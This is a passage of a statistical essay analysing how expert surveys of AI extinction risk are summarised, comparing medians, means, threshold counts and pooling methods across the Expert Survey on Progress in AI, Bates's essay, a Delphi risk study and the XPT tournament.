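If respondents share a probability scale, the test rules out no statement about their answers as meaningless. Opinions of 1% and 8%, for example, have a difference of 7 percentage points, a ratio of 8 and an odds ratio of 8.6, and which comparison is apt depends on its purpose. A planner weighing expected losses needs the difference in probability. A statistician asking how much evidence separates the two opinions would use the odds, because under Bayes's rule evidence multiplies the odds. Similarly, the median of 5% and the mean of 14.4% are both facts, on this assumption,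 about the credences of the researchers who answered, and the disagreement is over which of them a reader should want.

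## "The median researcher says 5%": the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The median of 5% comes from a survey that Katja Grace has led since 2016 at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition. The team looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, found 20,066 email addresses, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 1,600 addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) responded.

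Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. These lower response rates make the results a less reliable estimate for the whole field, but they don't affect whether "the median is 5%" is meaningful.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of a 2024 edition but gives no probabilities of extinction. Researchers still use the 2023 answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses them as the human benchmark for 241 language models.

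### The four questions

Grace and colleagues gave each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the questionnaire short. The question about extinction came in three versions, and each respondent saw only one. All three began with "What probability do you put on" and gave the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", differing only in the cause they named and the time limit.

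| Version | Cause | Time limit | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% |
| Century | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% |

All respondents received a separate question about long-run impact. They were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and were asked "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity in the long run. They divided 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the last. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, from 2,704 answers.

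Among academics, the medians for the five outcomes were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These add up to 75%, but each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, so no single "median researcher" holds all five opinions. Each median comes from whoever was in the middle on that outcome, usually a different person each time.

### The median as a count

Stevens's observation that the person at the median stays there under any order-preserving change has a two-line proof:

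- Put an odd number of credences in order, c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ, and call the middle one m.
- A strictly increasing f keeps that order, f(c₁) ≤ f(c₂) ≤ … ≤ f(cₙ), so the middle report is f(m).

Statisticians call this property equivariance. If everyone distorts their credence in the same way, the median report is therefore the one given by the person with the median credence, but we can't infer that credence from the report alone. A median report of 5% corresponds to a median credence of 0.25% if everyone reports the square root of their credence, or 22% if everyone reports the square.

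The proof needs an odd number of answers, because with an even number the usual median is halfway between the two middle ones, and f needn't preserve midpoints. All three versions of the extinction question drew an odd number. The long-run question drew an even number, but its two middle answers must both have been 5%, because AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 post in which Grace defends the survey's methods, gives the 47.5th percentile as 5%, the same as the median.

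Under private distortion, the proof doesn't apply at all, because the person with the middle report may not have the middle credence.

A median can also be stated as two counts. If the median is 5%, at least half the respondents wrote 5% or more, and at least half wrote 5% or less. In terms of a reference draw, at least half think the outcome is at least as likely as drawing the one marked ball from twenty, and at least half think it is no more likely than that.

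Respondents weren't asked about balls, so translating their answers into balls requires an assumption about how they use numbers. It is enough for each respondent to use "5%" correctly, writing more than 5% when their credence is above one in twenty, less when it is below, and 5% when it is equal. They don't otherwise need to share a probability scale. Someone who writes 80% for a credence of 60%, or 1% for a credence of one in a million, is still on the correct side of 5%. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and points out that this doesn't affect the median. It would matter if people wrote 5% when they meant something far smaller.

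### "Between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least 10%"

Grace and colleagues also report that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents put the chance of something as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. These figures are the lowest and highest of four separate percentages, one for each question, not a margin of error. The 37.8% is for "extremely bad" outcomes on the long-run question. The 51.4% must be for the control version, because the other questions had a median of 5%, which means at least half the answers to them were 5% or less.

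Counting also reveals an error in the preprint. One passage describes these percentages as the share of people who answered "greater than 10%", while the heading of the matching chart has "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the control version's median was 10%, which means at least half its answers were 10% or less and 51.4% can't have been above 10%. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) uses "at least". Two other figures in the preprint are harder to explain. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the topic put the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, but in the next table the median for such people is 5%. If both tables group respondents the same way, at least one of those figures is wrong.

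The claim can mean that 51.4% wrote 10% or more, which is a fact about the answers, or that 51.4% have a credence of at least 10%, which is a claim about people and fails under private distortion. If Maria reports the square root of her credence and Tom the square of his, she is counted with a credence of 1%, because she writes 10%, and he is left out with a credence of 30%, because he writes 9%.

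Under shared distortion, the people in the count have higher credences than those outside it. A single threshold separates them, but nobody knows what credence it corresponds to. If all the respondents report the square roots of their credences, the threshold is 1%. An analyst could still say that more people in one group than in another are above the threshold. To equate it with a one-in-ten draw, the analyst has to assume that respondents use "10%" correctly, just as interpreting the median required assuming that they use "5%" correctly.

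Threshold counts and medians therefore carry the same sort of information. For a median, the analyst fixes the share of answers at one half and looks up the probability, and for a threshold count the analyst fixes the probability and looks up the share. Other percentiles work like the median, and a few together describe the answers much better than the median alone. Kauk reports that on the general version the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. So about 66 of the 1,321 researchers, if they meant what they wrote, thought extinction or a similar catastrophe at least 70% likely, and at least as many wrote 0%.

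### How round numbers hold a median still

Respondents typed in their own numbers, and many chose 5%. On the long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 37.8% gave them at least 10%. So a fifth of respondents answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and presumably most of them answered exactly 5%.

A block of identical answers in the middle makes the median hard to move. If 42 of 100 respondents answer below 5%, 20 answer 5%, and 38 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. It would still be 5% if seven people dropped from 5% to 1%, or if eleven rose from 5% to 50%. It also wouldn't change if all 38 people who answered 10% or more went to 99%.

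Something similar happened in the real survey between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. The 2022 median would also have doubled if slightly more than another 2% of respondents had written 10% instead of 5%. An unchanged median is therefore weak evidence that opinion is stable, and a doubling may reflect only a small change.

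This affects how much we can infer from the survey's consistency. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016, though a similar survey by other researchers found 2%. In the *FAQ*, Grace notes that the median on the extinction question was 5% both for the whole group and for respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She argues from this that the 5% didn't come from worried people being keener to take part. The argument works because it only requires the median to stay at or above 5% without those people. But the match doesn't mean that all respondents think alike. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal had a median of 9%, and the block of answers at 5% was large enough to keep the whole group's median at 5%.

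The clustering of answers also makes the medians less sensitive to dropout. Grace considers the worst case, in which the least worried 5% of people who started the survey left before the end, and another 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true medians would then be the current 47.5th percentile for the long-run question and the current 45th for the extinction question, both of which are still 5%. This covers only people who started the survey, not the 85% who never responded.

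Rounding makes the count of people at or above 5% uncertain, because some who wrote 5% may have had a credence of 3% or 4%. If about two fifths of the people between 5% and 10% on the long-run question had rounded up from below 5%, fewer than half the respondents would really put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The median credence would then be slightly less than 5%. That error is small for most purposes, but it would make "at least half" false. One way to avoid false precision is to report a range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a survey of a Harvard audience that adapted the general version but offered ranges, and the median answer was "40–60%".

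### "68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad"

Of the survey's headline claims, the finding that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad needs the fewest assumptions. An analyst counts the respondents whose total for the two good outcomes is larger than their own total for the two bad ones. It doesn't matter whether Maria's numbers run higher than Tom's, because the analyst never compares them. The count doesn't use a threshold either, so "5%" and "10%" needn't mean anything in particular. The remaining 31.7% aren't all pessimists, since they include anyone whose two totals were equal. Everyone answered on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

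This comparison is between two totals, and a private distortion can change which total is larger, even though an increasing function preserves the order of any two of a person's credences. Suppose someone's credences are 1% for extremely good, 48% for on balance good, 26% for on balance bad and 25% for extremely bad, so that bad outcomes lead 51 to 49. If that person exaggerates the differences by squaring each number and rescaling the results to total 100%, good outcomes lead by about 64 to 36.

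The rule that the answers must add up to 100% gives some protection to comparisons between the good and bad totals. Suppose a person applies one fixed function f to every credence, and the five answers always add up to 100% without any rescaling. Moving all the credence from one outcome to another, so that x and y become x + y and 0, must then leave the total unchanged. So f(x) + f(y) must equal f(x + y) + f(0), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are straight lines. With five outcomes, the line is f(x) = ax + (1 − a)/5, where a is above 0 and at most 1. If a is below 1, the function pulls every answer towards 20%. Because there are two good outcomes and two bad ones, it multiplies both totals by a and adds the same amount to each, so the larger total stays larger.

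That leaves people who distort their credences and then adjust them to fit, as in the example. An analyst could account for them too, because Grace and colleagues published the anonymised answers. The analyst would compare each respondent's two good numbers with their two bad numbers. If the larger good number is at least as high as the larger bad one, the smaller good number is at least as high as the smaller bad one, and at least one comparison isn't a tie, then no increasing distortion can put the bad total ahead. The number of such people would be a lower bound on the number of optimists, even under private distortion.

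Other claims combine this comparison with a threshold. Of the optimists, 48.4% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Classifying people as optimists requires only comparing each person's own answers, but applying the threshold requires 5% to mean the same thing for all of them. If it does, optimists who gave at least 5% make up 33% of all respondents, while everyone who gave at least 5% makes up 57.8%. So most of the people who saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

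### Combining answers to different questions

Only about a quarter of respondents answered the century version, so some readers thought few people had answered any question about extinction. Grace replies that nearly everyone answered some version and that the answers can be combined. If some people give at least 5% within a hundred years, others at least 5% from loss of control, and others at least 5% from any AI cause at any time, then the whole group must put the overall chance at 5% or more.

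One argument for this relies on coherence, meaning that a person's credences obey the rules of probability. Extinction by AI within a century and extinction through loss of control of AI are both cases of extinction by AI, so a coherent person can't give the century version or the control version a higher probability than the general one. At least half the people who got each version wrote 5% or more. If they are coherent, at least half of each group, and therefore at least half of everyone, would also have written 5% or more for the general version. This argument doesn't need random assignment, so it would work even if all the industry researchers had received one version and all the academics another.

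A different argument relies on random assignment instead of coherence. The 1,321 people who got the general version are a random half of the respondents, so their median is a good estimate of what the median would have been if every respondent had got that version. Their answers are enough to support the claim that the median respondent puts the overall risk at about 5%.

The answers are evidence against coherence, though coherence isn't needed here. The control version describes a narrower event than the general version, but its median was higher in both 2022 and 2023, at 10% against 5%. Private distortion can't explain this if each person would use the same increasing function for both versions, because someone who is no more confident in the narrower event would then give it a number that is no higher. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups should have had similar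 credences and reporting habits, and the control version's median shouldn't have been higher except by chance. Comparing the two medians is therefore informative even under private distortion, because each group's answers show what the other group would have said.

Some respondents may have read the control version as asking what would happen if humans couldn't control advanced AI, and so given a higher probability. Others may have committed what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy, in which an added detail makes an event seem more likely because it is easier to imagine.

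The difference between 5% and 10% may overstate the problem, since a small shift in opinion can move a median from one round number to the next. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more is a better guide. It was 51.4% on the control version and at least 41.2% but below 50% on the general version. The gap is about 1 to 10 percentage points, and, apart from sampling error, at least that proportion of people would have given the narrower event the higher number. The true proportion could be much larger, because the gap misses people who would do so with both answers on the same side of 10%.

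Answers to the extinction question are similarly odd when compared with answers to the long-run question, which nearly everyone answered alongside it. "Extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction and perhaps other disasters, but only 37.8% of respondents gave them a probability of at least 10%, while 41.2% or more gave extinction that probability. The long-run question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise the probability of extremely bad outcomes further above that of extinction, unless respondents expect weaker AI to be more dangerous. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey*, a January 2024 review of the results on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. That is logically possible, but it seems more likely that the question's format affected the answers.

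The same doubt applies when AI Impacts calls the finding of at least 5% "robust across question variants". The general and century versions have the same median, which could mean that respondents expect nearly all the danger within a hundred years. The commenter on LessWrong found it far-fetched that much of the risk is more than a century away. But respondents might also have paid little attention to the time limit and written 5% for any question about AI and extinction, or the answers might have differed too little to move the median. We can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody answered more than one version.

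It would help to ask the same people both versions, preferably in random order and separated by other questions. An analyst could then count how many people gave the narrower event the higher number, and that count would be meaningful under private distortion.

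## "The mean is 14.4%": averaging and pooling probabilities

The 14.4% is the mean answer to the version of the extinction question with a hundred-year limit, where the median was 5%. Grace and colleagues also found the mean well above the median on the other two versions.

| Version | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points |
| Control | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points |
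| Century | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The gap arises because the answers are skewed, spreading much further above the median than below it. An answer can be at most 5 points below a median of 5%, but up to 95 points above it. On the general version, half the respondents wrote 5% or less, and they added at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half added at least 13.7 points, so their own average was at least 27%. About one respondent in twenty wrote 70% or more, and these respondents added at least 3.5 points, more than the whole lower half.

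A mean can also be stated in terms of reference draws. Suppose each respondent to the century version has an urn in which the share of marked balls equals their answer. Someone who picks a respondent at random and then draws one ball from that respondent's urn has a 14.4% chance of drawing a marked ball. Treating this as a claim about credences assumes that answers match credences across the whole scale, whereas the median required only that people used "5%" correctly. If everyone who answered 70% or more on the general version had a credence half as high as their answer, the mean would fall by at least 1.75 points and the median wouldn't change.

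The mean of the typed numbers can still be informative without that assumption. It was 3.2 points higher for the narrower control version than for the general version. Given the standard deviations and the number of answers, random assignment alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points, and would produce one as large as 3.2 less than once in a hundred times. So chance is an unlikely explanation for the incoherence in the medians, however individual respondents distorted their probabilities when reporting them. The means for the general and century versions, which had the same median, differ by 1.8 points in the direction that coherence requires. This is weak evidence that respondents noticed the time limit, since chance would produce a gap of that size nearly one time in ten.

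### When two averages disagree about which group is higher

Comparing two groups by their mean credences is riskier. Suppose three people in group A all answer 5%, while three in group B answer 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

| Summary | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 7.03% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5% | 1.34% |
| Median | 5% | 1% |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Group B's odds are 0.001001, 0.0101 and 0.25. Their product is about 0.00000253, so their geometric mean is the cube root of that, 0.0136, which corresponds to a probability of 1.34%.

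Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of log-odds and converting back. Group B's log-odds are −6.91, −4.60 and −1.39, with a mean of −4.30, compared with a mean of −2.94 for group A. Log-odds are a strictly increasing function of probability, so switching from probabilities to log-odds preserves the order of all six answers, but it reverses the order of the two groups' means.

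The comparison reverses because the two scales measure distance differently. In probability, the 20% answer is 15 points above group A's 5%, which more than offsets the combined shortfall of the other two answers, 4.9 and 4 points below. In log-odds, the 20% answer is 1.56 above, while the others are 3.96 and 1.65 below. Under shared distortion, we cannot tell which scale's distances match those between the respondents' beliefs, so "group B is more worried on average" has no definite truth value.

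### Which averages survive which distortions

Mathematicians have worked out which summaries avoid this problem. Suppose a rule F turns n answers into one number, with all of them strictly between 0% and 100%. If everyone reports through the same function f, the summary of the reports should be what f makes of the summary of the credences:

F(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) = f(F(x₁, …, xₙ)), for every continuous, strictly increasing f from this range onto itself.

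The summary must therefore be one of the answers, and Group B's mean of 7.03% isn't one of them. Some f leaves Group B's answers of 0.1%, 1% and 20% unchanged but moves 7.03% to 10%, which makes the left side of the equation 7.03% and the right side 10%.

The rule must also pick the same rank every time. For any two sets of three distinct answers, some increasing f turns one set into the other, so a rule that picks the middle answer from one set must pick the middle answer from all of them. If the rule counts respondents equally and is continuous, which extends the result to tied answers, it must be an order statistic: the lowest answer, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The median of an odd number of answers is an order statistic.

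Private distortion, where a different increasing function may distort each person's answers, leaves far fewer usable summaries. Suppose Maria's answer is higher on the second of two questions and Tom's is lower. Separate increasing functions can turn her rise into any other rise and his fall into any other fall, so a rule whose comparisons survive must rank the two questions the same way in every such case. Either the summary always rises, however small Maria's rise is, or it always falls, however small Tom's fall is. If the rule is continuous, it must then ignore Tom's answer in the first case and Maria's in the second. The same holds for larger groups, and the only useful summary left is one chosen person's answer.

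Stronger scales allow proper averages. Aczel and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied which formulas can merge several people's numerical judgements, given the scale type of each. The case of two people who use ratio scales with separate units shows how such results work:

- Multiplying Maria's numbers by a and Tom's by b must multiply the merged number by some constant that depends only on a and b.
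- If the rule returns 1 when both answer 1, that constant is F(a, b), so F(ax, by) = F(a, b) × F(x, y).
- In particular, F(a, a) = F(a, 1) × F(1, a). When both people answer a, the result should be a, and if they count equally the two factors are the same. Each factor is therefore √a.
- So F(x, y) = √x × √y, which is the geometric mean.

The same proof with addition in place of multiplication gives the arithmetic mean for people whose scales have separate zeros but a common unit.

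Odds can be any positive number, so the result about ratio scales applies to them directly. Suppose Maria always reports three times her true odds and Tom always reports half of his. The geometric mean of their reported odds is then too high by a factor of √1.5 on every question. If their pooled reported odds for one event are twice those for another, the same is true of their pooled true odds. No other pooling rule that weights people equally and returns the shared answer when everyone agrees has this property. But few people can have a habit that simple. Someone who writes 5% for anything unlikely, for example, isn't multiplying their odds by a constant.

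On a shared probability scale every rule passes the test, so a preference for one average over another needs other grounds.

### Linear and geometric pooling

Statisticians call the combining of several people's probabilities pooling, and they judge the rules by how the pooled number behaves. Let pᵢ be person i's probability, oᵢ their odds, and wᵢ their weight, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the two main rules are the averages already met:

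- **Linear pooling:** p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ
- **Geometric pooling of odds:** o = o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and then p = o/(1 + o)

Linear pooling gives the same total whether one pools the probabilities of separate outcomes and then adds them, or adds first and then pools. This matters for the extinction question because "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" combines two outcomes. Suppose Maria gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9%, while Tom gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. Both put the chance of one or the other at 10%. Linear pooling gives 5% for each outcome, which adds up to 10%. Geometric pooling gives 3.1% for each, or 6.1% in total. A survey that asked about the two outcomes separately would therefore get a lower total from geometric pooling than one that asked about them together, even if the respondents' opinions were the same.

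Geometric pooling has a different virtue, external Bayesianity. Suppose Maria gives an event 50% and Tom gives it 10%, and both then see evidence that they agree is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes's rule, each multiplies their odds by nine, so Maria moves to 90% and Tom to 50%. Geometric pooling gives 75% whether we pool before or after updating. Linear pooling gives 79% if we pool before updating and 70% if we pool after.

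A defender of linear pooling can answer that the weights should have changed. The evidence was more likely under Maria's opinion than under Tom's, so if each was equally likely to be right beforehand, Maria's weight should now be 0.74. With that weight, the average of 90% and 50% is 79%, which removes the discrepancy. Linear pooling therefore suits a case that treats the opinions as rival hypotheses, one of which is correct, while geometric pooling suits one that treats them as the views of people whose weights should stay fixed as evidence comes in.

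With three or more outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that gives the same probabilities whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling, and that keeps an outcome at 0% when everyone puts it there. But unless one person gets all the weight, linear pooling is not externally Bayesian (updating on shared evidence before pooling can give a different result from updating after).

The rules differ most over answers of exactly 0%. In a geometric pool, a single 0% answer with positive weight makes the product of the odds zero, so the result is 0%. If someone else answers 100%, their odds are infinite and the pool is undefined. At least 66 of the 1,321 respondents to the general version wrote 0%, so a geometric pool of those answers can't give a usable figure unless the analyst replaces the zeros. Replacing 66 zeros with one in a million instead of 1% would cut the pooled odds by 37%, and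 replacing them with one in a billion would cut them by 55%. Either change would move the linear pool by about 0.05 percentage points. Grace suspects that many zeros stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but nobody knows how small those fractions are, and the geometric pool depends on their size.

Grace and colleagues use linear pooling to forecast when AI will reach various milestones. They fit a curve to each person's answers, showing the probability that the milestone arrives by each year, and then average the curves. The averaged curve gives a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could outperform humans at every task. With linear pooling, the probabilities for separate periods add up to the probability for the combined period. But the early date is sensitive to a confident minority. If a tenth of respondents were certain of arrival by 2027, the pooled chance would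 be 10% even if everyone else thought it impossible.

### From 23% to 1.6% with the same respondents

The choice of average can change a headline figure several-fold. Bates entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. The essay puts the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, given that someone invents artificial general intelligence.

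The essay uses a chain of six steps from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith. The steps run from strong incentives to build advanced systems, through the difficulty of building ones that do what people want, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the judgement that this would be an existential catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and also asked them directly for the overall probability.

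Pooled by the geometric mean of odds, the six steps came to 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%. Their product is 18.7%. Answers to the direct question, pooled the same way, came to 23.2%.

Bates reached 1.6% with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, usually drawing on six different people, and then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of all the results. Bates also gave figures for other ways of combining the answers.

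| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply the six averages | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Ask for the overall probability | Not given | 23.2% |

The first two arithmetic means should match, apart from chance and a few missing answers, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the computer picks the answers independently. The essay's conclusion puts the simple average of the mixed results at "perhaps around 15%", which is inconsistent with this, so 9.65% is the figure to use. With that figure, the choice of average makes a sixfold difference on the mixed results.

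The geometric column is stranger. Averaging the answers to each step and then multiplying gives 18.7%, while multiplying each respondent's answers and then averaging the products gives 1.6%. Geometric pooling gives extra influence to answers near 0% or 100%. It raised the averages for most of the six steps, which had high answers, and lowered the average of the products, many of which were tiny.

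Critics argued for the arithmetic mean with an example about two coins. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The chance that both land heads is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. Someone offered a bet that pays $80 if both land heads and costs $20 otherwise should take it, because the average gain is $5. Pooling the two probabilities with the geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which would wrongly imply that the bet loses money on average.

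The same reasoning counts against using 1.6% as an overall probability. Bates describes the simulated results as the risk levels of worlds we might live in. If they are, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean, by the law of total probability. For example, if there is a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5% to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

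Bates replied that the results are closer to forecasts by different people, for which the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default. Its supporters cite two large comparisons of forecasting records in which it did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. This is a fair reply about people's own forecasts, but the 5,000 products aren't forecasts that anyone made. Bates accepted that almost every respondent put the overall risk above 1.6%, and a number below nearly everyone's estimate is hard to regard as the group's opinion.

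Mixing different people's answers is a separate problem from the choice of average. A critic imagined two people: Aida, who gives each of the six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 47%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%. Mixing their answers first lowers the arithmetic mean to 2.6% and the geometric to 0.1%, because nearly every mixture contains at least one of Aida's low numbers. Mixing treats a person's answer on one step as unrelated to their answer on the next. The essay itself calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Bates found only modest correlations in the survey, but the arithmetic mean is 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together and 9.65% when they are mixed.

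Extreme answers also affect the result a great deal. When Bates took another critic's suggestion and left out the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step, the 1.6% rose to about 7%. The essay had also replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, because its calculation with odds doesn't work for those values. It left other answers unchanged, so someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who wrote 100%.

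The largest gap in the table is between people's direct answers and the products of their own six steps. The geometric mean of odds is 23.2% for the direct answers and 2.3% for the products, so a typical respondent's direct odds were about thirteen times the odds their steps implied. Perhaps respondents expected catastrophe by routes that skip some of the steps, as several critics did, or perhaps they didn't lower their overall answer enough for a chain of six conditions. Neither explanation involves pooling, and we can't use a better average to determine which set of answers expresses what the respondents believe.

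Bates's main point was that any single average hides the spread. He gave the example of someone who buys a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learns that the risk is 50% if a certain electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. The buyer should find out who did it, because the two cases call for different precautions. That is a good reason to publish the whole distribution. But until the buyer finds out, a fair insurance premium still depends on the arithmetic mean of the two risks, weighted by how likely each is. Similarly, a funder who thinks each of the 42 respondents is equally likely to be right, and wants to know the expected loss, needs the arithmetic mean of their answers, which is 17.3% for the six-step answers.

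### "18 of 24 risks exceed 10%"

In a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They reported that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This headline finding rests on a linear pool, although it sounds like a count of opinions. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between.

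For each risk, such as cyberattacks or false information, an expert divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so the threshold is far below extinction. The headline is conditional on organisations and governments adding no further measures against AI risks.

The statistic that crossed 10% is the arithmetic mean of the percentages experts assigned to the catastrophic level. A footnote in the paper calls the figures "panel means" and describes 10% as a reference level for comparison, not an objective threshold. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead states that 18 risks "carry ≥10% probability", above a chart of the experts' mean probabilities.

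A mean above 10% doesn't imply that most experts gave more than 10%. If nine experts answer 2% and one answers 95%, the mean is 11.3%, but only one expert is above 10%. If eight answer 11% and two answer 0%, the mean is 8.8%, although most are above 10%. The general version of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI has a mean of 16.2%, so the risk of extinction exceeds 10% by the Delphi study's standard, yet fewer than half the respondents gave 10% or more.

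In the Delphi study, the mean for false information was 12.8%, and 71 experts had claimed relevant knowledge. If all 71 rated it, that mean guarantees only that at least three of them gave more than 10%, though the true number is presumably much higher. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so anyone can count how many experts put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for each risk. The count would still require respondents to use "10%" correctly, but it wouldn't depend on how far above 10% the most worried experts went.

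The "18 of 24" figure counts the risks whose panels gave a mean above the threshold. It isn't any expert's opinion, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and each risk had its own panel, ranging from 34 raters for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. As the paper notes, the figure also isn't the chance that at least one of these catastrophes will happen, because the study didn't ask for that and the risks are probably correlated.

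Some of the 18 means may be above 10% only because of sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for false information, for example, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. Dangerous capabilities, which has the highest mean of the five risks that the study rated most severe, has a mean of 21.5% and an interval entirely above 10%, from 16.9% to 26.4%. With "pragmatic" measures against AI risks in place, the number of means above 10% drops from 18 to five. Those five are all 11% or 12%, so a small change in the answers could bring them down to 10% or below too.

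The form of the question could also move means across the 10% threshold. The experts divided 100% among five levels, so, as with the long-run question in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a fixed distortion that keeps the total at 100% can only pull every answer towards 20%. If it pulls every answer a fifth of the way, a mean report of 10% corresponds to a mean credence of 7.5%. The 24 means would keep their order, because the same linear function applies to all of them, but the number above 10% would change.

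Another of the study's headline results, the ranking of risks by mean severity, fails the test in a simpler way because it depends on how the levels of harm are numbered. Saeri and colleagues number the levels from 1 to 5 and average the numbers. The levels are in order, but there is no basis for treating the steps between them as equal. Level 3 covers up to 99 deaths, level 4 up to a million, and level 5 more than that. Competitive dynamics, the risk that an AI race leads developers to release unsafe systems, scores 3.49, and the centralisation of power scores 3.47. Changing the number for catastrophic harm from 5 to 10 keeps the levels in order but reverses the ranking of these two risks, with competitive dynamics at 4.32 and power centralisation at 4.37. This happens because experts gave catastrophe a mean probability of 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 18.0% for power centralisation.

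## "Experts put the risk eight times higher": the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Both groups answered the same questions about extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which must be right because Hadshar's own table shows answers from 88 superforecasters. Only 29 or 30 of the experts, depending on the question, specialised in AI.

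Those 30 people weren't a random sample of AI researchers. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement work on existential risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The results are therefore weak evidence of what experts in general think.

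Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead researcher, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, they revised their forecasts after seeing those of other teams. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

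The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions about dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. This gives participants a reason to learn how others use numbers, but much less reason to make sure that their own number equals their credence.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Permanent disempowerment, which the Expert Survey on Progress in AI counts alongside extinction, didn't count as either.

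### A gap that grows in points and shrinks as a ratio

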